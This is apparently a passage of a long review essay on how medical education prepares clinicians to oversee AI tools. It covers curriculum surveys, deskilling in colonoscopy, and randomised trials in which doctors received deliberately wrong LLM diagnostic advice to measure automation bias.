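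Burk-Rafel and Wachter propose continual practice with and without AI, simulated cases that contain planted errors, and assessments that separate the trainee's contribution from the algorithm's. Planted errors seem promising because there is some evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors after seeing some in training. But if half the simulated outputs are wrong, trainees can do well by being suspicious, and they may then reject too many outputs from a tool that is wrong in 2% of real cases. If the simulation also used a 2% error rate, trainees would see about 50 cases for every error, and few timetables would have time for that. A compromise would be to make errors more frequent than in practice, tell trainees so, and score them on the correct outputs too.

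Burk-Rafel and Wachter would make room for the new skills by cutting some memorisation while keeping the foundations of physiology, the mechanisms of disease and pharmacology. In AAMCNews' *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that students needn't know the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs or memorise the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions that releases energy in cells. The choice of what to cut also affects oversight, because a doctor is unlikely to notice a false statement about a drug she never studied. She also can't check the statement properly by looking it up with the tool that produced it.

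### How much statistics or programming a clinician needs

Educators mostly agree that clinicians should understand something about how AI works, but disagree about how much. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, compares knowledge of how AI tools function with the anatomy and physiology that every medical student learns. Schubert and colleagues write that the average clinician will not need to code, and that conceptual understanding, practical experience and critical appraisal skills are enough. The Toronto framework includes measures such as sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, but leaves it to each course whether students learn to calculate them.

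Leaving out the calculations may be a mistake, because a clinician needs some of them to combine a model's output with her own judgement. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and puts the chance of sepsis at 40%, but the first Epic model has given no alert. In the Michigan study, the model gave no alert in 67% of hospitalisations with sepsis and 83% of those without. She can update her estimate in three steps:

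- A 40% chance is the same as odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67.
- The absence of an alert multiplies these odds by 0.67 / 0.83, or about 0.81, which gives 0.54.
- Odds of 0.54 are the same as a probability of 0.54 / 1.54, or about 35%.

The lack of an alert should therefore hardly reassure her. The calculation assumes that the model is independent of what she saw at the bedside. If both depend on the same signs, the lack of an alert should probably reassure her even less.

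This takes school arithmetic and two figures from a local test of the model, but no programming. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on one of the specialties that AI has affected most. Its core competencies include appraising evidence, recognising the limits of algorithms, and appropriate reliance and oversight, but not programming. The review also cites a survey of 155 radiology residents in Turkey in which 90.3% had no programming knowledge, so a course that required coding would have to teach it first.

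The case for more technical training is strongest where clinicians have no data scientists to rely on. Schubert and colleagues suggest that clinicians in low- and middle-income countries may on average need higher skills, because they may have to adapt models from elsewhere and judge whether these suit their patients. A small hospital without data scientists could face a similar problem. For better-staffed hospitals, Schubert and colleagues recommend training a select group of doctors to the expert tier to work closely with machine learning researchers. On that view, an ordinary clinician needs enough statistics to interpret an output and ask for the local figures, and a few colleagues need the skills to produce or check those figures.

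### Whether trainees should first learn to reason without AI

Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish three ways that relying on AI could damage clinical skill. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an essential skill. Mis-skilling occurs when errors or bias in an AI system reinforce the wrong behaviour. All three could weaken oversight, since a doctor who can't interpret a case herself has little to compare the model's answer with.

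The main evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months before the change with those in the three months after.

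| Colonoscopies | Total | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the change | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the change | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the change | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

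Deskilling is a plausible explanation, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of equal length, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the unaided rate before the change, even though trials have generally found that such tools increase detection. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help within three months, or the patients or working conditions had become less favourable. The study didn't test whether the doctors noticed growths that the AI had missed, which is the skill they would need for oversight. Because all of them had learned colonoscopy without AI, the results aren't direct evidence about never-skilling.

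The argument about never-skilling rests mainly on the difference between experts and beginners. Hill's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* quotes Wachter as saying that he knows which questions to ask an AI tool and can tell a good answer from a bad one, but that a first- or second-year student can't. In the opinion piece *AI made me a better doctor. It’s made medicine students worse*, the physician Rachael Bedard similarly credits AI with improving her own practice but worries about her trainees. Wachter told AAMCNews that trainees should learn to write a note before using software that writes it for them, and should list possible diagnoses themselves before seeing the AI's.

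A 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* proposes training students in three stages, according to Developments Today. Students would first show that they can reason without AI, then learn how far to trust its outputs, and only then use it under supervision. OnlineMedEd reports that the article also introduced the term "false proficiency" for performance that looks competent but collapses without AI. An examination that allowed AI throughout would not detect this problem.

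A long period without AI is open to practical objections. Hill cites a national survey in which 88.7% of US medical students used ChatGPT, so a ban might mainly lead students to hide their use from teachers. AI can also help people learn. Abdulnour and colleagues expect it to improve simulations, provide immediate feedback, and take over rote tasks so that learners can concentrate on harder ones.

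A more radical objection is that doctors' unaided reasoning may lose much of its value. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* essay reposted by the investment firm Khosla Ventures, rejects Wachter's view that doctors working with AI will provide the best care, and favours AI alone for medicine's cognitive work. If this view is right, there is a stronger case for teaching doctors when not to override an output, though they would still need their own reasoning to catch the remaining errors.

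The disagreement may be smaller in practice, because trainees can reason first and use AI a few minutes later. Wachter would like tools that require trainees to give their own answer and then criticise it. Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) used a similar order in a study of medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students had to make their own judgements before working with an AI's notes on a patient, and the AI had little effect on the quality of their final notes. One score fell, probably because the AI often left out how long the patient had been having symptoms. Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that the order may have protected the students' reasoning, but testing this would require a comparison group that saw the AI's notes first. Most of the students also wrote nearly acceptable notes unaided, so the result may not apply to weaker students, who are at greater risk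 of never-skilling.

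## What programmes teach now: surveys and course evaluations

Most North American medical schools now report teaching something about AI. The AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025) covers the 2023–24 academic year and is based on replies from 182 of 208 schools (88%). AI was in the curriculum at 140 of them (77%), compared with 88 of 166 (53%) the year before, and was part of required teaching at 107 (59%). These figures are fairly reliable for the US but less so for Canada, where only 3 of 13 schools replied.

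The survey provides little information about how deeply schools teach AI. The AAMC asked whether a school's curriculum covered AI, so a school with a single lecture could answer yes, and the AAMC does not report hours of teaching. Roughly 80 schools answered further questions about topics. In their required courses, 60 taught basic concepts, 57 taught social, ethical and legal aspects, and 41 taught the use of AI in patient care. The list of topics did not include recognising a wrong output. The AAMC planned to close its 2025–26 survey on 16 October 2026, so newer figures should follow.

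The reported share is much lower for formal curricula on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum says 14% of medical schools have one, and credits the finding to Educause, an association for technology in higher education. Both figures could be right, because a school can mention AI in a lecture without having a formal curriculum on generative AI.

For *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education*, Enériz Janeiro, Pitombeira Pereira and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of response rates by reading the published 2025–26 curricula of all 52 Spanish medical schools. Ten schools had a course mainly about AI, six had a related course that touched on it, and 36 had neither. The courses were worth 3 to 6 credits and made up an average of 1.17% of the degree. At about 25 to 30 hours of work per European credit, including private study,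 a 3-credit course takes perhaps 75 to 90 hours. That is much more than one lecture, but few students have to take such a course. Enériz Janeiro and colleagues count only one as compulsory, at Jaén, although they also list a first-year course at Córdoba as "basic", and basic courses are normally compulsory in Spanish degrees. Their method would miss an AI lecture inside a radiology course, which the AAMC's question would have caught.

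There is less evidence on residencies, the programmes in which US doctors train for a specialty. *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education* describes AI teaching at every stage of medical training as a patchwork. According to a news report, *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026), internal medicine programme directors also described formal teaching as inconsistent, while residents were already using generative AI informally.

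Surveys of individuals also find little formal training. In *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, 90 of 1,366 French health professionals and students (6.6%) had received any, and 78.3% of those who answered a further question wanted it. *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare* found that 12.3% of 154 students, interns and residents had formal training, yet 61% felt prepared to work with AI. Few surveys count hours of teaching. *AI Education for Fourth-Year Medical Students* (Abid, Murugan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study in which 66.5% of students reported zero hours on AI. Use has grown faster than teaching. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 US physicians said they used AI at work.

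Some of these percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* reports a figure of 88.7% for US medical students who have used ChatGPT. The researchers contacted 188 schools, 14 agreed to pass the survey on, and 177 students completed it, for an estimated response rate of 2.3%. Students who use ChatGPT were presumably more likely to open a survey about it. Surveys like this can show that many trainees use AI without having been taught about it, but they are poor evidence of the exact share.

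### Why the training is hard to fit in

A full timetable is the obvious obstacle to teaching more about AI. Banerjee, Chiew and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical education*, surveyed 210 trainee doctors in London in late 2020, with a response rate of 72%. They reported that 92% of the trainees thought their curriculum had too little on AI (the discussion section gives 82%), but they also described medical curricula as "already saturated with limited room for new topics". *AI in Psychiatric Education and Training From 2016 to 2024* found the same worry about overstretching the curriculum in psychiatry, mostly in expert opinion. Students also report a lack of time. In *Perceived knowledge, attitude, and practice of artificial intelligence among medical students*, a survey of 894 students in Guangxi, China, 62.3% said their study load left them too little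 time to apply AI.

Schools give time to what accreditors and examiners require, and they have mostly not required AI. There is little direct evidence that this keeps AI out of courses. Banerjee and colleagues found applied AI widely absent from clinical training curricula and recommended examining doctors on it. Enériz Janeiro and colleagues offer their census as a basis for accreditation standards and minimum national competencies, which suggests that Spain had no such standards for AI. If AI is not examined, students have good reason to spend their time on subjects that are, such as pharmacology.

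Schools also lack teachers. In Guangxi, 73.5% of students named a lack of guidance from teachers as a barrier, and 78.9% named a lack of textbooks and courses. *Readiness and Knowledge of Medical Students and Staff in the UAE* found that 6 of 45 teachers at one medical school had learned about AI during their own studies. Most had learned about it at conferences. A hospital would naturally ask its senior doctors to teach its juniors. For *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues (2026) surveyed one senior clinician at each of 75 emergency departments in the UK and Ireland. Of the 65 who replied, only three had any training in machine learning, and one of those had an accredited qualification.

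Teachers who use AI don't necessarily teach its limits. *Strategic Overview & Phases of AI in OME*, from the association of US osteopathic medical colleges (AACOM), describes a survey of 715 teachers. More than six in ten used AI every week, and 48.5% planned to bring it into their teaching within a year. But a teacher can do that by having an LLM write quiz questions, without teaching anyone how it fails.

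Educators also have no agreed definition of AI literacy, so it is unclear what a course should teach students to do. Ma, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students*, reviewed work published up to June 2024 using a definition written for the general public, which covers knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with its ethics. Of the 18 proposals they found for what medical students should learn, all included ethics and 16 included the safe use of clinical tools, but only seven included basic skills in evaluating a model's performance. They then proposed their own definition, with foundational, practical, experimental and ethical parts.

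The programmes actually taught covered evaluation even less. Of the 11 that Ma and colleagues found, one explicitly covered critical evaluation of AI models, while three taught basic programming. These priorities seem wrong for oversight, since far more clinicians will have to judge a model than build one.

Finally, course content goes out of date. Enériz Janeiro and colleagues recorded whether each of the 11 Spanish AI courses included generative AI in 2025–26, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. Two did, six did not, and there was no information for the other three. Some students were therefore taking an AI course that left out the kind of AI they were most likely to be using. Some topics stay useful longer than others. A student who learned about dataset shift in 2019 can still use the idea, but she would have heard little about hallucination.

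### Ways round the timetable

The option that requires the least change is to teach AI inside existing courses, since this needs no new slot and can use the existing examination. Medical students already learn sensitivity and positive predictive value for blood tests, and the same arithmetic works for a sepsis alert, so a statistics teacher could replace one example with another. Evidence-based medicine, in which students learn to appraise research before acting on it, is an obvious place to teach the habit of checking an LLM's claims. According to *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education*, students rarely learn to compare outputs with clinical guidelines or the primary literature. But automation bias isn't a statistical topic, and anything more than a change of example would displace other material from the statistics course.

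Stanford has instead made AI teaching compulsory for all its medical and physician assistant students, including those who would never choose an elective on AI. Its dean, Lloyd Minor, told WBUR that the curriculum starts with how LLMs work, how developers train them and how they differ from an internet search. The readings and recorded talks are on a public website, so other schools can use them free. But the materials need constant updating, and somebody has to run the programme. Stanford created a post for this, and its holder, Jonathan Chen, told the AAMC that it "did not exist three months ago". A smaller school could use the videos more easily than it could pay for a similar post, but videos can't give students practice with wrong outputs.

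Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine in New Jersey works with the health system that owns it, and part of Charles Binkley's job as the health system's director of AI ethics and quality is to connect the two. "Health systems are not going to wait for medical schools to teach about AI," he told Becker's Hospital Review. The school set up a task force of clinicians, students, alumni and others to define competency in AI and decide how to teach and measure it. The school also shows students how to examine the inputs and trustworthiness of tools such as OpenEvidence, and trains teachers to supervise the use of these tools. Like Wachter, Binkley wants students to write their first clinical note without AI.

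An arrangement like this could let students practise on the tools they will later oversee, and perhaps see how accurate those tools are locally. It takes clinicians' and managers' time. The school was still working out when and how to introduce the subject. The arrangement would also be harder to copy at a school that sends its students to six hospitals, each with different software.

India's health ministry has launched an online programme on AI for doctors across the country, run by the National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences (The New Indian Express, 2026). According to Deccan Herald's *AI Revolutionizes Medical Classrooms* (2026), the board wants specialist trainees to evaluate AI tools critically, and students now learn to ask whether a diagnostic model built on Western patients is accurate for Indian ones, which is a question about dataset shift. The same article cites a review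 in which 91.2% of Indian medical students had no formal AI training.

An online course needs few teachers, which matters in a country with so many doctors to train. But supervising participants' practice and keeping them watching are harder online. The New Indian Express describes the programme's launch and aims but gives no enrolment figures or results, so its effect on how well doctors oversee models is unknown.

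### A workshop, an elective and a diagnostic exercise

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from teaching artificial intelligence to medical students in Canada*, describe a five-week workshop they ran three times between February 2019 and April 2021. The first round had 8 students at the University of British Columbia. When the workshop moved online, 222 medical students and 3 residents from eight Canadian schools registered for the second round, and 126 medical students took part in the third.

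Six medical students and three instructors with engineering degrees designed the workshop. The instructors proposed theory, and the medical students kept what seemed clinically relevant. The final version covered basic statistics, data preparation, common types of model and neural networks (models built from layers of simple units), and ended with published studies and the students' own projects. Students completed partly written programs, for example to train a model that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. They also learned how a model can be wrong about a subgroup if its training data weren't diverse, and discussed a guideline that uses a decision tree to decide which children with head injuries need a scan.

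The organisers collected feedback and revised the workshop after each round. Students had found the first version dense and too theoretical, so the second had one-hour sessions, less lecturing and more case studies. Students liked the programming, but attendance fell over the weeks, especially online. Some students wanted advanced signal processing, while others lacked the mathematics for it. Hu and colleagues report no test of learning and say they do not yet know how much the students will retain. The workshop shows that a small team can attract a few hundred medical students to a course on AI, which was useful to know in 2020, but it does not show that any of them became better at judging a model.

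The elective at Emory University in Atlanta was much smaller. Abid and colleagues offered it to fourth-year students from May 2021 as a one-month course, with at most three students a month. Students worked through free online courses and papers, met weekly with a laboratory group, and completed at least one project. They could review the literature on AI in their specialty, look for sources of error and bias in three public datasets, or write a proposal for an AI tool. Students who could already program could choose a technical track, in which they trained a model themselves, but only 2 of the 19 students who finished the elective did so.

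Abid and colleagues asked students to rate their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.5 among the 15 who answered before the elective and 4.1 among the 12 who answered afterwards. Self-rated technical skill fell from 2.6 to 1.9, although a fall that size could be chance in so small a group. Abid and colleagues explain that students had overestimated their skills until they saw how complicated it is to develop a model. If so, the lower score is a sign of learning, and it is harder to treat the higher score for understanding as one too. They acknowledge that self-reported confidence is a flawed measure.

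Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, measured what second-year medical students did in an exercise reported by the US health system MaineHealth. The students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a diagnostic case in a web application. Each student ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again, and rated how much they had been influenced by the AI. The researchers scored both rankings against preset criteria.

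After using the AI, 65 of the 185 students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and 94 showed no change. The class improved overall, and students who had started badly gained the most. But more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed would have done better to ignore the AI.

The ratings of influence are more worrying. Students who improved and students who got worse both said that the AI had influenced them more than unchanged students did. They could tell that the AI had changed their rankings, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. The students had already heard a lecture on the limits of AI, so the lecture clearly didn't protect all of them. It is harder to say whether it protected any of them, because they all heard it before making both the first ranking, without a chatbot,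 and the second, with one.

### Kirkpatrick's four levels

In the 1950s, the American training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed four levels for evaluating a course, which medical educators still use. The first, reaction, is whether people liked the course and found it useful. The second, learning, is whether their knowledge, skills or attitudes changed. The third, behaviour, is whether they act differently at work. The fourth, results, is any change in the outcomes of that work, such as patients' health in a hospital.

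Ma and colleagues did not sort their 11 programmes by these levels, but their descriptions of what each programme measured allow it. The middle column applies the levels to a hypothetical course on sepsis alerts.

| Level | What an evaluator would look for | Highest level reached, of 11 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Nurses rate the course as useful | 5 |
| Learning | Nurses can work out how many alerts are false | 6 |
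| Behaviour | On the ward, nurses dismiss false alerts and still call a doctor to a sick patient without an alert | 0 |
| Results | Fewer patients with sepsis receive treatment late | 0 |

Counting six at the learning level is generous, because five of them relied on students' ratings of themselves and only one used an objective test of knowledge. Courses described elsewhere have used similar measures. Li and colleagues cite a three-day programme for radiology residents that combined lectures, laboratory sessions and discussion. After the programme, the residents were more confident in their knowledge of AI, and 75% found the content applicable to their work.

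Even very brief teaching can raise people's confidence. Leonard and colleagues' survey of emergency departments included a three-and-a-half-minute video explaining terms such as deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). Before the video, 32% of the clinicians said they understood deep learning. Afterwards, those who were unhappy with their first answers could answer again, and the figure rose to 57%. If a few minutes can produce a gain of 25 percentage points, a similar gain after a month-long course is weak evidence that participants can find a model's mistakes.

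The MaineHealth exercise is difficult to place on Kirkpatrick's levels, but it is probably best described as a good test of skill, at the learning level. It recorded what students did with an AI's output, which is closer to oversight than any questionnaire. But Kirkpatrick's behaviour level is about conduct at work, and students who know they are in an exercise, with one case and no patient waiting, may be more careful than they would be on a night shift.

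Evaluations stop there for practical reasons. To measure behaviour, researchers have to follow people into their jobs and know which of the model's outputs were wrong, and most medical students won't have a job for years. Results for patients are even harder to measure. In the Michigan data on the first Epic sepsis model, only about one in 38 hospitalisations with an alert gave doctors a chance to improve on what they were already doing. A course could therefore change how nurses respond to alerts and still have an effect on patients too small to detect without a very large study.

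### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

Most of these evaluations measured students before and after a course without comparing them with similar students who didn't take it, so a rise in scores could have several causes besides the teaching.

Students can do better on a second test for reasons other than the teaching. A student who took a month-long elective in 2023 also spent that month reading about ChatGPT and hearing friends talk about it, so she would have picked up some of her new knowledge anyway. People also often do better the second time they answer the same questions, and at MaineHealth they had longer to think as well. Some students may have found a better diagnosis on the second attempt without any help from the chatbot.

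The gains among the weakest MaineHealth students need particular caution. Students who rank the diagnoses badly at first are usually a bit unlucky as well as a bit weak, and the bad luck tends not to recur. The lowest scorers would therefore be expected to improve on a second attempt even without the AI, an effect called regression to the mean. They also had the most room to improve. The AI may well have helped them most, but the comparison can't separate its help from these effects.

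Students who drop out can also distort an average, though we can sometimes calculate the largest effect they could have had. Three fewer students answered the second Emory survey than the first. If all three had rated their understanding at 1, the lowest possible score, the second average would have been about 3.5 instead of 4.1. That is still well above the first average of 2.5, so dropout can't account for the whole rise.

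Results from students who volunteer for a course may not apply to other students. *A Case-Based Framework for Teaching Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Education* describes both an optional event on AI and a compulsory one-hour session for 140 fourth-year students. Before the teaching, 62.5% of participants in the optional event gave AI the highest rating for importance in the curriculum, compared with 20.8% in the compulsory session. Eight of the 11 programmes in the review by Ma and colleagues were electives and two more were extracurricular, so most of the published evidence comes from students who were already keen.

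A control group would deal with most of these problems without taking more class time. At MaineHealth, half the class could have heard the lecture before the exercise and the other half straight afterwards. Comparing how many in each half followed the AI to a worse answer would have shown whether the lecture helped. But one class would probably be too small. About 14% of the students got worse, and if a lecture cut that to 7%, researchers would need roughly 600 students, more than three classes of that size, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

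## Trials of trained doctors given wrong AI advice

Three randomised trials in Pakistan come closer to measuring oversight than most course evaluations do, because they recorded what doctors did with an LLM's advice. In two of them, the researchers deliberately made some of the advice wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led all three. The doctors had all taken a course on using LLMs before they worked on vignettes, which are short written patient cases.

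### Diagnosis with and without GPT-4o

The earliest trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether an LLM helps trained doctors. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 60 licensed doctors to use ordinary resources with or without GPT-4o. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. According to a copy of the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the comparison group could use anything except an LLM, including medical databases and Google without its AI summaries.

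The registration required at least 10 hours of training, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers. According to LUMS, the doctors completed 20 hours, which included learning to recognise when the AI is wrong.

Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, sets out the scoring. For each vignette, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose a top diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group the doctor was in awarded points as follows:

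- one point for each plausible diagnosis
- one point for partly correct findings or next steps, and two for fully correct ones
- one point for a reasonable top diagnosis, and two for the most correct one

If the graders marked the findings separately for each diagnosis, a perfect answer earned 23 points, and only two of those points depended on the top diagnosis. A doctor could in principle choose the wrong disease and still score about 90%.

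Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2), and both groups took about ten minutes per case. However, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so they must have missed or rejected some good advice. These doctors did outscore it in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

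Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit from GPT-4 in a trial of 50 physicians, whose median score was 76% with it and 74% without it. The contrast with the large benefit in Pakistan doesn't show that training made the difference, because neither trial compared trained doctors with untrained ones. The trials also used different models, and the unaided doctors in Pakistan scored only 43%, so an LLM had far more room to help them.

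### Errors in three vignettes out of six

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe their plan for a second trial, to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT-4o. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course that covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

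All the doctors worked on the same six vignettes. One group of 22 received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should have been able to identify them. The researchers randomized the order of the vignettes so that nobody could spot a pattern.

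In a made-up example of such an error, a man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his arms. These are signs of a tear in the wall of the aorta. An altered recommendation might instead list a heart attack as the diagnosis and drugs that prevent clotting as the treatment, which could kill him. A doctor who thought about the blood pressure readings would have a reason to reject the advice.

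Three graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| Average per case | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations. About 70% of those in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

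The averages understate the drop on the three altered vignettes, because both groups had the same advice on the other three. If the groups did equally well on the unaltered vignettes, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses came from the altered ones. The gap on the altered vignettes would then be twice as wide, about 29 points, with doctors who got the wrong advice choosing the correct diagnosis roughly 62% of the time instead of 90.5%.

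But I would not attribute that whole gap to automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. A doctor who spotted a planted error and rejected the recommendation would still have lacked the help the other group got. In the earlier trial, that help raised the reasoning score by 27.5 points. That is almost the same as the 28-point loss on the altered vignettes, which comes from doubling the adjusted difference of 14.0 points.

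The match may be a coincidence, since doctors with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 71% in one trial and 85% in the other. Still, the match means doctors who rejected every wrong recommendation could have scored about as badly as these doctors did. The researchers would have needed a third group with no advice to tell how much harm the wrong recommendations did beyond the loss of good ones.

### Everyone had taken the course

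The trial also had no untrained doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the trial therefore neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. The trained doctors lost 14 points on average, which is compatible with the course having helped, done nothing or done harm. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss. If they would also have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 7, it made the loss worse, perhaps by making doctors more confident in the tool.

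The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of training still diagnosed less accurately when some of the advice was wrong. A hospital therefore can't substitute a course like this one for checking a tool's accuracy.

The size of the loss also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half of the recommendations in the altered group contained an error, which is probably far more than a doctor would meet in practice. Using the estimates above, and assuming that doctors respond to each error in the same way, the share of correct top diagnoses would change like this:

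| Recommendations that are wrong | Top diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| 50% (as in the trial) | 76% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 2% | 90% |

A lower error rate therefore makes the average loss much smaller, but it does not help the patients whose doctors still receive wrong advice. The assumption may also overestimate the doctors' performance, since people tend to check a reliable tool less.

Vignettes differ from practice in ways that could raise or lower the measured effect of wrong advice. A doctor reading a vignette has the important facts on one page and about 12 minutes to think, with no other patients waiting, but she can't re-examine the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on these tools comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas doctors in a consultation are still gathering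 information when the advice arrives.

OpenAI has also released several newer models since GPT-4o. This matters less than it might seem, because the researchers planted the errors to measure how doctors respond to them. But a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### Radiologists, students and experience

Before LLMs were common in medicine, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect wrong advice can have on specialists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but that the researchers had made up. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the following 40 were wrong.

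| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. Their advantage presumably came from knowing mammograms well rather than from knowing about AI, which supports the worry that trainees who rely on AI early will be poor at catching its mistakes later. As Sánchez notes, the readings had no consequences for patients and the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so the percentages aren't estimates for a real screening service.

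This experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without it, and in some of the scans the AI had marked a bulging artery that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The false marks therefore made inexperienced readers do worse than they did without AI, while very experienced readers seem to have ignored the marks.

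AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A nurse who sees no sepsis alert could miss a case of sepsis in the same way.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students rather than trained doctors, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. The students answered 25 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US licensing examination. Some had no AI explanations, some had correct ones and some had plausible but misleading ones. Students given misleading explanations were less accurate than those given none. The correct explanations produced no significant improvement.

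Students' confidence also rose with AI help, and those given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or not, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial on the trial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026). Telling students to check the AI when they feel unsure would therefore not have helped much. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision might make a difference, since these students worked alone and had not yet reached clinical training.

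It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. If that holds more widely, doctors would need practice in questioning a confident colleague as well as a course on how LLMs fail.

### A traffic light next to the recommendation

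*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, describes the Pakistani researchers' third trial. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without extra information about the recommendations' accuracy. The doctors could choose whether to open the recommendations. This time, the advice was wrong in three of the six vignettes for both groups.

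ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a display that showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, with a coloured light below it for the particular recommendation. The researchers set the colour by having three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation and averaging the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

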